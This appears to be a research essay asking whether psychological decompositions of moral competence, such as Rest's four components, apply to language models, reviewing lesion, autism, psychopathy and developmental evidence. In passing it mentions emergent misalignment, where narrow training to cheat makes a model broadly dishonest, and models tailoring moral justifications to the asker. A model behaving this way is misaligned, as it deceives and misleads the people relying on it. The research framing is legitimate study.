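# Whether human moral psychology decompositions transfer to language models

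## What are the components of moral competence, and what would transfer mean?

Moral competence is the ability to produce morally appropriate responses because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Psychologists who study it in people usually divide it into parts. A person has to notice that something moral is at stake, work out what would be right, care enough to do it, and manage to do it. Someone who is good at one of these can be poor at another. A component model is a theory that divides moral competence into parts that can vary separately.

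Large language models now give moral advice and do work that affects other people's interests. Researchers describe and test them using terms that psychologists developed for the components of human moral competence. This approach assumes that components that are separate in people are also separate in models. Models differ so much from people in origin and construction that this assumption needs its own evidence. If it holds, developers can test and repair each component separately. Otherwise, a test of "moral sensitivity" may measure little more than reading comprehension.

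### Rest's four components

Suppose a nurse sees a colleague write down a blood pressure reading that the colleague never took, and says nothing. Perhaps she thought the reading had been taken earlier and didn't realize that a patient was at risk. Perhaps she saw the risk but decided that loyalty to her colleague came first. She may have judged that she ought to report it but cared more about having a quiet shift. Or she may have set out to report it but lost her nerve outside the ward manager's office.

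James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, built a widely used component model out of these distinctions. He proposed that four processes must occur in a person's mind for that person to behave morally. Moral sensitivity is working out what one could do in a situation and whom each option would affect. Moral judgment is deciding which option is right. Moral motivation is putting that option ahead of other things one wants. Moral character, which later writers often call implementation, is having the strength and skill to carry it out.

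Moral behavior needs all four components, so a fault in any one is enough to explain the nurse's silence. In *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008), Rest's co-author Muriel Bebeau applies this to professional misconduct. She points out that even a person with a fully developed professional identity may miss a moral problem or fail to act on it effectively, and onlookers, who see only the behavior, will call the person unethical either way. Conversely, she notes that someone can comply with a professional norm without ever having thought about it.

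The four processes don't have to run in a fixed order. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024) describes moral motivation as possible without much sensitivity or reasoning, as in a nurse who wants to do right but doesn't spot the false entry.

Rest's theory not only lists the components of moral competence but also claims that they vary separately. Di You and Muriel Bebeau tested that claim in *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013), using the records of 385 dental students in five cohorts, with a separate measure for each component. According to the summary in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making*, a student's competence in one component had no correlation with competence in another. Rest's theory predicts this result, but noisy tests could produce roughly the same one. So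 could a sample with too little variation for a correlation to show, which is possible here because dental students have all passed the same admissions process. The study used well-validated measures, so noise is less of a concern, but the students may still have been too similar.

Most research has studied the judgment component, mainly with the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and asks people to rate and rank considerations that might bear on them. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) cites a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behavior had a statistically significant link to scores on the test. Judgment is therefore related to conduct but leaves much for other components to explain, and Rest and colleagues treat it as one construct among many. One proposed revision of the four-component list keeps sensitivity, splits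 judgment into theorizing and reasoning, and drops motivation and character.

### Malle and Scheutz's account

Rest wanted to explain people. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, wanted to know what a machine would need, and they took their list from the capacities that make people competent. They name four broad components:

- a system of norms, together with the language and concepts for communicating about them
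- moral cognition and affect
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

Norms and communication are additions to Rest's components. The nurse must have learned that records have to be true, and she needs words like "falsify" for what she saw. After she acts, she must still explain what she did to the ward manager and to the colleague, who may have an excuse worth hearing. Rest's motivation and character, however, both seem to fall under decision making and action, so a nurse who doesn't care and a nurse who loses her nerve would have a fault in the same component.

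A later version of the framework treats norms and moral vocabulary as two constituents, and judgment, action and communication as three activities that all depend on a representation of the norms. Because of this dependence, which a flat list would not show, damage to an agent's stock of norms should impair all three activities, whereas damage to communication could leave judgment unchanged. Language models are hard to test against this framework because fluent moral talk is the easiest thing to get from them. It is much harder to establish whether anything like a norm governs what a model does when it handles the ward's records.

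### Process, content and mode

Both of these models divide moral competence by process, meaning the tasks a person has to complete between seeing a situation and acting in it. Other psychologists divide it by content. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The nurse's case involves care for the patient, loyalty to the colleague and the authority of the hospital's rules, and two nurses with equally good judgment might weigh these differently.

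Moral competence can also be divided by mode of judgment. One nurse might hold that falsifying a record is always wrong, while another asks what harm a particular false reading is likely to do. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, quick emotional responses tend to support the prohibition, and slower, more effortful reasoning tends to support weighing the outcomes.

These divisions need not match. A person might be quick to notice cruelty and slow to notice disrespect, which would be a difference of content within a single process. Evidence for one division is therefore not evidence for another, and this applies to language models too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a linear classifier could recover moral foundations from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If that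 result holds up, it is evidence about whether models separate care from authority, but not about whether they separate noticing a moral problem from judging it.

### Dissociations, latent factors and training

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired or changed while another is not. The classic examples are clinical cases in which illness or injury disturbs one moral process and spares another. A single dissociation is limited evidence that two abilities use different machinery, since the impaired one may just be harder. Someone who is tired fails at calculus before addition, but this doesn't show that the two use different machinery. In a double dissociation, one case loses the first ability and keeps the second, while another case shows the reverse, so difficulty alone can't explain both. With language models, researchers can try to produce such cases on purpose by retraining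 a model or altering its activations while it runs.

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among observed scores. In the simplest version, the score of person or model $i$ on task $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the factor, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the task depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. If the scores and the factor have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other, then the correlation between tasks $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56. If the two tasks depend on two different factors, and those factors correlate at only 0.25, the figure drops to 0.14. This is how a table of correlations can count as evidence about hidden structure. But the structure is that of the differences between the individuals in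 the sample, which needn't be the structure inside any of them. Among children from four to sixteen, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age, and nobody concludes that one mechanism produces both. A sample of language models that runs from small and old to large and new has the same problem.

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including novels, court judgments, advice columns, philosophy, and probably published psychological tests and discussion of how people answer them. The resulting model can continue the writing of a virtuous person or a dishonest one about equally well. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant with a fairly steady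 manner. A model's ability to tell right from wrong in a text could come mostly from pretraining, and its tendency to act accordingly mostly from post-training. That would somewhat resemble the human gap between judgment and motivation, though it might be a different gap altogether.

### Four hypotheses about language models

Here, a human component model transfers if its boundaries predict which of a language model's abilities will vary together and which will remain when the others are changed. Being able to sort test questions under Rest's headings isn't enough, because questions can be sorted under any headings. The four main hypotheses about what the sorting would reveal predict different correlations and different effects of interventions.

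The first possibility is that models have the same components as people. If so, tests of sensitivity should correlate more with each other than with tests of judgment, even when their formats differ and after controlling for each model's overall capability. It should also be possible to change one component without changing the others. For instance, a model told to finish the paperwork fast might no longer raise the false blood pressure entry unprompted, but still recognize it and classify the falsification as wrong when asked. Ideally, researchers would also find the opposite case.

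The second hypothesis is that moral performance in models is general capability, a factor shared across benchmarks, so that models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Moral tests should then correlate with mathematics and reading tests about as well as their own reliability allows, and nothing distinctly moral should remain after subtracting the general factor. Weakening the model should lower all its scores together, and no intervention should damage moral ability alone. Rest and colleagues faced a similar objection about people. Between 30% and 50% of the variance in Defining Issues Test scores is associated with level of education, so a skeptic could call it a test of schooling or verbal skill. They reply with a review of more than 20 studies, which found that the scores predict outcomes such as behavior and gains from moral education beyond what verbal ability and general intelligence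 predict. That is a good answer for people, but it can't simply be carried over to models, because the differences between models have other causes.

The third hypothesis is that models do have something specifically moral, but that it is a single overall evaluative or character factor. Moral scores should then correlate with one another after controlling for general capability, regardless of component or content, and an intervention that changes one score should change the rest. A model trained to cheat in one narrow setting should become less honest and less kind in unrelated settings. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehavior, supports this hypothesis.

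The last hypothesis is that models have separable parts that don't match the human ones. Scores might cluster by whether a request resembles the harmful requests used in post-training, or by whose voice the model is writing in. An intervention might then change only one of these clusters, affecting some measures of sensitivity and some of judgment. This seems quite plausible given how models are trained. It is also the easiest hypothesis to misuse, since almost any untidy result will fit it unless researchers name the parts in advance.

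These hypotheses can be partly true together. General capability might explain most of what models can do on moral tests, while a character factor explains what they tend to do when nobody has asked a moral question. A study that mixes the two kinds of measurement may therefore find a structure that neither kind has on its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) stresses that information can be decodable from a model's internal states without the model using it in any robust or causal way. To show that a model uses a moral category found in its activations, researchers therefore have to change that representation and see what happens to the model's behavior.

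### Why similar answers cannot decide

Giving people and models the same dilemmas and comparing their answers would do little to distinguish the four hypotheses, because all four predict a good deal of similarity. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people have written a great deal about right and wrong, so a model is likely to give human-like answers whatever its internal organization. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio $P(\text{answers} \mid H_1) / P(\text{answers} \mid H_2)$ is close to 1, so the answers barely favor one hypothesis over another.

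The case of the silent nurse showed that four different faults can produce the same behavior. With models, good behavior can also have different explanations. An evaluator can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their road map for evaluating moral competence in models, and Freire and colleagues take it up. It is one form of the wider dispute over when performance is evidence of competence.

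Tests designed for humans depend on assumptions about how the test-taker arrives at an answer. The items of the Defining Issues Test are deliberately incomplete fragments of argument. Rest and colleagues explain that people fill in the meaning using schemas, which are general knowledge structures in long-term memory, so a high rating suggests that the person has the relevant schema. A model might give the same rating through a similar process, or because its training text contained the dilemma and a discussion of which considerations count as advanced. Asking the model to explain its rating doesn't help much, since Rest and colleagues doubt that even people can report the mental operations behind their judgments, as opposed to the results.

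Models can also match people's average answers while lacking the structure that gives those answers their meaning in people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* collects several findings of this sort. Some models endorse abstract principles but contradict them when judging concrete cases. Some adapt their moral justifications to who seems to be asking. Models' questionnaire scores can also vary little and relate only weakly to the other measures that the psychological theory links them to. A comparison of averages would miss all of these faults, and a model with any of them could still give the nurse sensible advice.

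## What do brain injury, psychopathy and autism show about separate moral processes?

Researchers have looked for dissociations in human moral competence mainly among patients with damage to one region of the frontal lobes, offenders with psychopathy, and autistic adults. They have also used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt one brain area in healthy people. The divisions they report are mostly finer than Rest's, and several split what he called moral judgment into parts.

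### Ventromedial damage and sacrificial dilemmas

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPC) is the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. Adults with damage there usually keep their general intelligence and can still state the rules of decent behavior, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied such patients to test whether emotion helps cause moral judgments or only follows from them.

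The study included six patients with VMPC damage on both sides of the brain, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere, and 12 healthy people. The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but all had abnormally weak bodily responses to emotionally charged pictures. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said yes or no to the action proposed in each. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, where the action itself is more upsetting, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

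The VMPC patients answered the nonmoral and impersonal scenarios much as the other groups did. On the personal dilemmas they said yes more often, with an odds ratio of 2.81 against the healthy group and 3.30 against the people with brain damage elsewhere. An odds ratio of 2.81 means that if healthy people said yes to a dilemma half the time, the patients would say yes about 74% of the time.

The difference came entirely from 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save several people. Healthy people disagreed with each other on these and took longer to answer. A larger share of the VMPC patients than of either comparison group said yes to each one. In the other eight, such as whether a parent should abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison groups agreed almost unanimously, and the VMPC patients rejected the action in all eight.

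Koenigs and colleagues conclude that people can lose an emotional aversion to hurting someone while keeping explicit knowledge of moral rules and the ability to reason about overall welfare. This is a single dissociation, because nobody in the study showed the reverse.

Koenigs and colleagues call the patients' answers "utilitarian", but the answers alone don't fully justify that label. Someone might say yes because they care more about the people who would be saved, because the rule against killing has less hold on them, or because they are readier to act in general. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the CNI model, which separates these influences by varying the consequences and the norms across a set of dilemmas. The patients' refusal to abandon the baby counts against a general tendency to say yes, but it doesn't show whether they cared more about the five or felt less about the one. Koenigs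 and colleagues favor the second explanation. The question's wording also matters, because "Would you … in order to …?" asks people what they would do, and a person can think an act is right and still be unable to imagine doing it.

Another objection comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. VMPC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness doesn't seem viable. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage blunts patients' feelings about other people but also leaves them bad at controlling their anger when someone provokes them directly. Their reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute,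 because the same injury can now explain both more emotion and less.

The emotional reading has some independent support. In healthy people, the stronger the skin-conductance response to a dilemma, the less likely they are to endorse the harm, and VMPC patients lack this response before they endorse it. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* attributes both findings to Moretto and colleagues. Several later studies have also found the same basic behavioral result. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies of patients with VMPC damage, frontal brain injury or frontotemporal dementia, all of which found that patients endorsed harm more often in high-conflict personal dilemmas. It is less clear exactly what the patients have lost. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex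 in moral judgment*, Hu and Jiang (2014) describe the region's function as underspecified and discuss a rival theory that it integrates different considerations into one overall judgment. On that theory, the patients might have normal feelings and normal reasoning but combine them badly.

### Why a harder task can look like a separate process

The 13 dilemmas on which the patients differed were also the ones that healthy people answered slowly and disagreed about. A skeptic could therefore say that the injury caused a slight general decline that showed only on hard dilemmas.

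The made-up scores below show how a double dissociation answers this objection. Each score is the percentage of cases that a person judges in the usual way.

| | Condemning failed attempts to harm | Excusing accidental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 95 | 80 |
| Anna | 92 | 50 |
| Ben | 60 | 79 |

Anna's scores alone prove little. Excusing an accident may be the harder task, because you have to set aside an injury that is right in front of you. A small general decline could therefore lower her score by thirty points on that task and by three on the easier one. Ben's scores rule out that explanation. If both tasks drew on one ability, and having more of it never lowered a score, Anna's better score on attempts would mean that she has more of the ability than Ben, and her worse score on accidents would mean that she has less. Both can't be true, so the tasks must depend on at least two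 things.

With few cases per person, a gap like Anna and Ben's can come from noise. The argument also doesn't show what the two things are, since one could be a moral process and the other a habit of using the lenient end of the rating scale.

Opposite results on a single task don't count as a double dissociation. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory and for imagining scenes. When given moral dilemmas, these patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, the opposite of what VMPC patients do, and they showed more emotional arousal. This is evidence that brain damage in general doesn't make people more likely to approve of the sacrifice. But a single process that can be too strong or too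 weak would produce both results. For example, hippocampal patients might have more emotional aversion than healthy people, and VMPC patients less.

### Attempted harm and accidental harm

Anna and Ben resemble two groups of real people. Suppose Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. She may believe it is sugar or poison, and it may be either. This gives four cases: a harmless act, an accident, a failed attempt and a successful poisoning. The accident and the failed attempt are the informative cases because the intention and the outcome don't match.

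In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) gave 24 scenarios of this kind to nine VMPC patients, seven people with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than either comparison group did (p ≤ 0.001), but didn't differ reliably on the other three kinds of case. All nine patients rated failed attempts, such as Grace trying to poison her friend and failing, as more permissible than accidents, such as Grace poisoning her friend by mistake.

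The patients still rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, so they had registered the intention to some degree. Young, Bechara and colleagues think the patients understood what the person intended but lacked the usual emotional reaction to it, which would make representing a harmful intention and responding to it emotionally separate processes. The researchers didn't measure emotion during the task or separately test how well the patients understood beliefs, so this explanation relies on earlier work with such patients. Two findings count against the difficulty objection. No group took longer over failed attempts, and typically developing children learn to condemn attempts well before they learn to excuse accidents, so the patients seem to have passed the harder task despite failing the easier one.

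*Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011) found the opposite pattern in autistic adults. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. First, 13 autistic and 13 neurotypical adults took a standard test of it, which uses stories about someone with a false belief, and the groups didn't differ in accuracy or speed. The same autistic adults, whose average IQ was 120, and 15 neurotypical adults then judged moral scenarios like those above. The autistic adults rated accidental harm as less permissible than the neurotypical adults did (p < 0.009), but the groups' other ratings didn't differ reliably. The neurotypical adults judged failed attempts much more harshly than accidents, whereas the autistic adults didn't reliably distinguish the two.

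| | Failed attempts | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nine patients with VMPC damage | More lenient than comparison groups | No reliable difference |
| 13 autistic adults | No reliable difference | Harsher than comparison group |

Moran and colleagues describe the two studies together as a double dissociation and correctly use it to argue against task difficulty as an explanation. The two separate processes would be reacting to a harmful intention and using an innocent intention to excuse a bad outcome. Of the claims in this area, this one comes closest to the pattern that a component model needs.

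Still, half of the table is differences that the studies didn't find, and the studies were too small to find most differences. A study of nine patients and eight healthy people has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. For 13 people against 15, it has to be at least about 1.1. This matters because the VMPC patients and the autistic adults seem to have made the same kind of mistake, giving too much weight to what happened and too little to what the person meant. Someone who made only this mistake would be too lenient on attempts and too harsh on accidents. If both groups made it, but the VMPC patients were also a bit lenient in general and the autistic adults a bit harsh, the table would look the same. The groups' normal ratings of harmless acts and successful poisonings count somewhat against this explanation, but ratings near the ends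 of a seven-point scale don't have much room to move.

Moran and colleagues report another separation, between understanding a false belief, which the autistic adults could do, and using it in a moral judgment. This is only a single dissociation, and they call the moral task a kind of "stress test" for theory of mind, which makes it harder by design than the ordinary test. Raphael Bernier, an autism researcher consulted for The Transmitter's *‘Mind blindness’ affects moral reasoning in autism*, noted that the study can't show whether the adults understand false beliefs or have just learned to solve the tests.

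Most later studies also find that autistic people judge accidents more harshly. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites several studies with this result and one exception, by Baez and colleagues. However, autism does not affect only one process. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* reports that autistic adults gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas than comparison participants and described weaker emotional reactions to them. VMPC patients do the same, which makes it harder to treat the two groups as opposites.

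### Magnetic stimulation

Patients' brains differ in many ways besides the injury under study, and autism shapes a person from early childhood. Transcranial magnetic stimulation avoids some of these problems. A coil held near the scalp briefly disrupts activity in the tissue below it, so researchers can compare the same healthy person's judgments with and without the disruption. Young, Camprodon and colleagues aimed the coil at a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe (*Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, 2010).

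They ran two experiments, with eight and then 12 participants. Disrupting the region made people judge failed attempts to harm as more permissible than they did after stimulation of a nearby control site. The effect was modest. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, told MIT News that stimulation doesn't reverse moral judgments but "just biases them". Stimulating the control site left judgments almost identical to those of people who had received no stimulation, so discomfort or distraction is unlikely to explain the effect.

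The experiments were meant to separate the use of beliefs from the use of outcomes in moral judgment. They show only a single dissociation, because no stimulation impaired the use of outcomes while leaving the use of beliefs intact. The results also don't fit easily with the patient studies. Moran and colleagues suggest that poor functioning of the stimulated region could explain why autistic adults judge accidents harshly. But the clearest result of disrupting it in healthy people was leniency about failed attempts, which VMPC damage also produces. A reasonable explanation is that judging an attempt takes two steps, reading the intention and then reacting to it, and that a fault in either step leads to the same answer. If so, we can't tell from a person's answer which step has failed.

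Follow-up studies haven't produced one clear pattern. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, observe that stimulation mainly affects judgments of attempted harm in some experiments and of accidental harm in others. They suggest that the region has more than one function and that different experimental designs reveal different ones. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, one arrangement of the electrodes reduced blame for failed attempts, and swapping the electrodes increased blame for successful harms. If the region simply brought beliefs into moral judgment, we would not expect the second effect,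 because belief and outcome agree in a successful harm.

Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014) found a possible double dissociation in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt either the right temporoparietal junction or the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. Disrupting the prefrontal site made people less willing to sacrifice someone in personal dilemmas, and disrupting the temporoparietal site did the same in impersonal ones. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because each site affected a different kind of dilemma. But the two effects appeared when the pulses came 2.5 seconds into the decision, one of four timings the researchers tried, so the result needs a replication that fixes the timing in advance.

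### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy combine shallow emotion and a lack of empathy with persistent antisocial behavior. An influential early study suggested that they have trouble with moral judgment itself, although they look like people who know what is right and don't care. In Rest's terms, knowing but not caring would be intact judgment with defective motivation.

Children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (Blair, 1995) tested whether ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals drew this distinction. The psychopathic patients failed to draw it reliably. The proposed explanation is that someone who doesn't empathize with victims can't see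 their suffering as a reason that holds regardless of authority. If so, psychopaths would know which acts break the rules but have trouble grasping why some rules matter more. This is again a single dissociation. Autistic people mostly do draw the distinction but have trouble understanding other people's beliefs. Psychopaths usually don't have that trouble, so the two groups together seemed to provide a double dissociation.

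However, *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the patients erred by tending to say that no transgression would be acceptable, no matter who permitted it. They treated talking in class like hitting. This would be surprising in people who lack a moral sense, but it makes sense for people in detention who want to convince the staff that they respect rules.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) dealt with this by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which made it pointless to call everything a moral wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict performance, although IQ and some narrower psychopathic traits did. This result deserves more weight than Blair's because the sample was much larger and the task was better. It removes most of the support for the claim that psychopathy involves a general failure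 to distinguish moral from conventional rules, and therefore for the apparent double dissociation with autism.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) reached a similar conclusion using dilemmas in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. Their 14 psychopathic offenders showed the same pattern of judgments as other offenders and healthy people, including more reluctance about personal harm than impersonal harm. This is hard to reconcile with the emotional account of the VMPC results, because psychopaths also have blunted emotions and should have given more utilitarian answers. But 14 people is a small sample for claiming that there is no difference. Later studies have found differences in some samples and not in others, and *Rational, emotional, or both* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found a small relationship overall. In the paper's own offender sample, total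 psychopathy scores had no meaningful link to moral decisions, but separate components of psychopathy predicted different decisions, so a total score may hide effects that cancel out.

Some of the disagreement may arise because studies ask different questions. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both "Is it acceptable to …?" and "Would you …?" about each dilemma. Psychopathic traits predicted more utilitarian answers to the second question but not the first, and harder scenarios can't explain the difference because the dilemmas were the same. Koenigs and colleagues also asked their VMPC patients a "Would you …?" question, so their result may partly reflect what the patients were willing to do, even though their paper's title refers to judgments. However, the students' choices were hypothetical, and few students are psychopaths.

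Two further findings complicate the idea that psychopathic people have normal moral judgment. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, American online workers said either what they personally found acceptable or what society would accept, and the results suggest that psychopathic traits go with differences in both. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. When the researchers separated judgments about causing emotional distress from judgments about causing physical harm, they found an effect of psychopathic traits in community samples. Psychopathic people may therefore make normal judgments about standard dilemmas but abnormal ones about frightening someone.

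### Which separations are well supported?

The best-supported separation is between knowing moral rules and having the usual emotional response to harming people. It has appeared in several kinds of patient, and both skin-conductance data and answers to dilemmas support it. It remains a single dissociation, and it is still debatable whether these patients lack the feeling itself or the ability to use it.

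There is also fairly good evidence that people can keep their moral knowledge while losing some of their motivation to help others. Most of the psychopathy studies ask only about hypothetical choices, but *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* measured what people did. Its 25 patients with VMPC damage, a large number for such a rare injury, chose between resting and working to earn rewards for themselves or for someone else. They put in less effort for the other person than 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people did. Damage to the medial part of the region made people less prosocial, while lateral damage made them more prosocial than patients with damage elsewhere, so the VMPC is probably not a single component. Reduced caring also doesn't always mean reduced motivation. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with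 impaired empathy*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) point out that such patients might be unwilling to empathize or might be unable to do it accurately. None of these studies describes a person who is strongly motivated to do right but whose moral judgment is selectively damaged.

The argument for separating the condemnation of harmful intentions from the excusing of innocent ones has the best logical structure, because it rests on a double dissociation, which differences in task difficulty can't easily explain. But the evidence comes from nine patients and 13 autistic adults, and five of the patients had also taken part in the study by Koenigs and colleagues. A stronger test would be a single study that compares both groups with the same comparison participants and includes enough people to detect moderate differences. The argument for separating the understanding of beliefs from their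 use in moral judgment is weaker, since the moral task is probably just harder.

The claim that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventional ones has the weakest support. It was based on ten patients who had a motive to look good, and a larger study that reduced this motive didn't support it.

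## Do child development and individual differences support the same components?

The studies of patients and offenders used small, unusual samples. If moral competence has separate parts, they should also show up in ordinary populations. Children should acquire them at different ages, and adults who are good at one shouldn't always be good at the others. Research on these questions uses much larger samples and supports some separations, but mostly not the ones Rest proposed. It also shows how much psychologists still disagree about what the parts of human moral competence are.

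### Intentions and outcomes in childhood

In 1981 Judith Smetana reported that three-year-olds already distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, the distinction that Blair later tested in psychopathic patients. Children learn to excuse accidents much later. Jean Piaget found in the 1930s that young children think it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose. According to Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), most of the children under about ten in Piaget's research judged the well-meaning child naughtier.

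Different ages of onset suggest different processes, because two judgments that relied equally on one ability should appear at the same age. As with the patients, though, one task may be harder than the other. Younger children might also lack an ability that isn't specifically moral. To excuse an accident, a child has to work out what the other person intended (theory of mind) and hold back a first reaction to the damage (executive function), and both skills improve a lot in these years.

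Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, looked for a change that these general skills couldn't explain. They read two stories to each of 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards its box but breaks his mother's mirror, and another throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The children said whether each boy was "bad" and "naughty" and whether he should be punished. Better theory of mind or self-control should help equally with both questions. If children began to consider intentions for one question before the other, their moral concepts would have to be changing too.

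Between ages four and eight, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points, and condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20. Answers to the two questions also differed. The table shows the percentage of children, across all ages, who said yes to the first question they heard.

| | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34 | 53 |
| Failed attempt | 77 | 56 |

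Four-year-olds showed no such difference between the questions, but the difference was clear at five and kept growing until eight. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first consider intentions when judging naughtiness, and that these judgments then limit what they think deserves punishment. In a statistical analysis of judgments about accidents, age affected judgments of punishment through judgments of naughtiness. This supports their conclusion only moderately, because the study tested different children at each age and so did not observe any individual child change in this order.

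The table doesn't rule out a single scale of badness either. Attempts rank above accidents in both columns, so the answers about punishment could simply follow that scale less closely. Evidence from adults is harder to explain this way. Suppose two nannies each leave a baby in a hot car while they shop. One car's vents happen to be open and the baby is fine, but the other baby dies. Adults tend to call the two acts equally wrong but punish the second nanny much more. According to Cushman (2008), judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the person's state of mind, whereas judgments of punishment are more sensitive to the harm caused.

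The age at which an ability seems to appear also depends on the test. When Cushman and colleagues looked only at the first story each child heard, older children were more lenient about accidents (r = −0.40), but age made no difference to judgments of attempts. For the second story, only judgments of attempts changed with age (r = 0.43). Only the first-story result fits the usual finding that children condemn attempts before they excuse accidents. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* considers further reasons why children might seem to ignore intentions. The story may not make the intention salient enough, or may mention it too long before the question, or the child may think that the boy with the ball was careless.

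Piaget and later Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children replace a concept of morality based on outcomes with one based on intentions. Cushman and colleagues instead find some sensitivity to both at age four, and adults still consider both. This fits the contrast between patients with VMPC damage and autistic adults, which also suggested that intentions and outcomes contribute separately to moral judgment. However, this work all concerns what Rest called moral judgment, so it provides little evidence about whether moral sensitivity, motivation and character are separate from it.

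### Correlations among Rest's components

Evidence about Rest's own list comes mainly from differences between adults. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality*, the dental school study described earlier, found correlations among the four components ranging from −0.08 to 0.34. These are low, though the top of the range isn't zero. The original raters had disagreed too much on the sensitivity scores, so the researchers randomly selected 120 students' portfolios and had them rescored before the analysis.

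An earlier study of dental students found a stronger link between moral sensitivity and moral judgment. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) describes the study's sensitivity test, in which students observe a professional interaction, take the dentist's part, and say what they would recommend and why. Raters score how many of the ethical issues each student noticed, such as whether the patient can afford the treatment. Sensitivity scores correlated with scores on the Defining Issues Test, which measures moral judgment, at 0.51 among first-year students and 0.24 among juniors, though the correlation among juniors was not statistically significant.

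Unreliable tests make such correlations look smaller than they are. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. The internal consistency of the sensitivity test was 0.61 for first-years and 0.78 for juniors. If the judgment test had a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlations would be about 0.75 and 0.31. Sensitivity and judgment would then look like nearly the same ability in beginners and like largely separate abilities two years later. It's tempting to say that training pulls them apart, but a correlation of 0.24 can only miss significance in a sample of fewer than about 70, so the gap could easily be chance.

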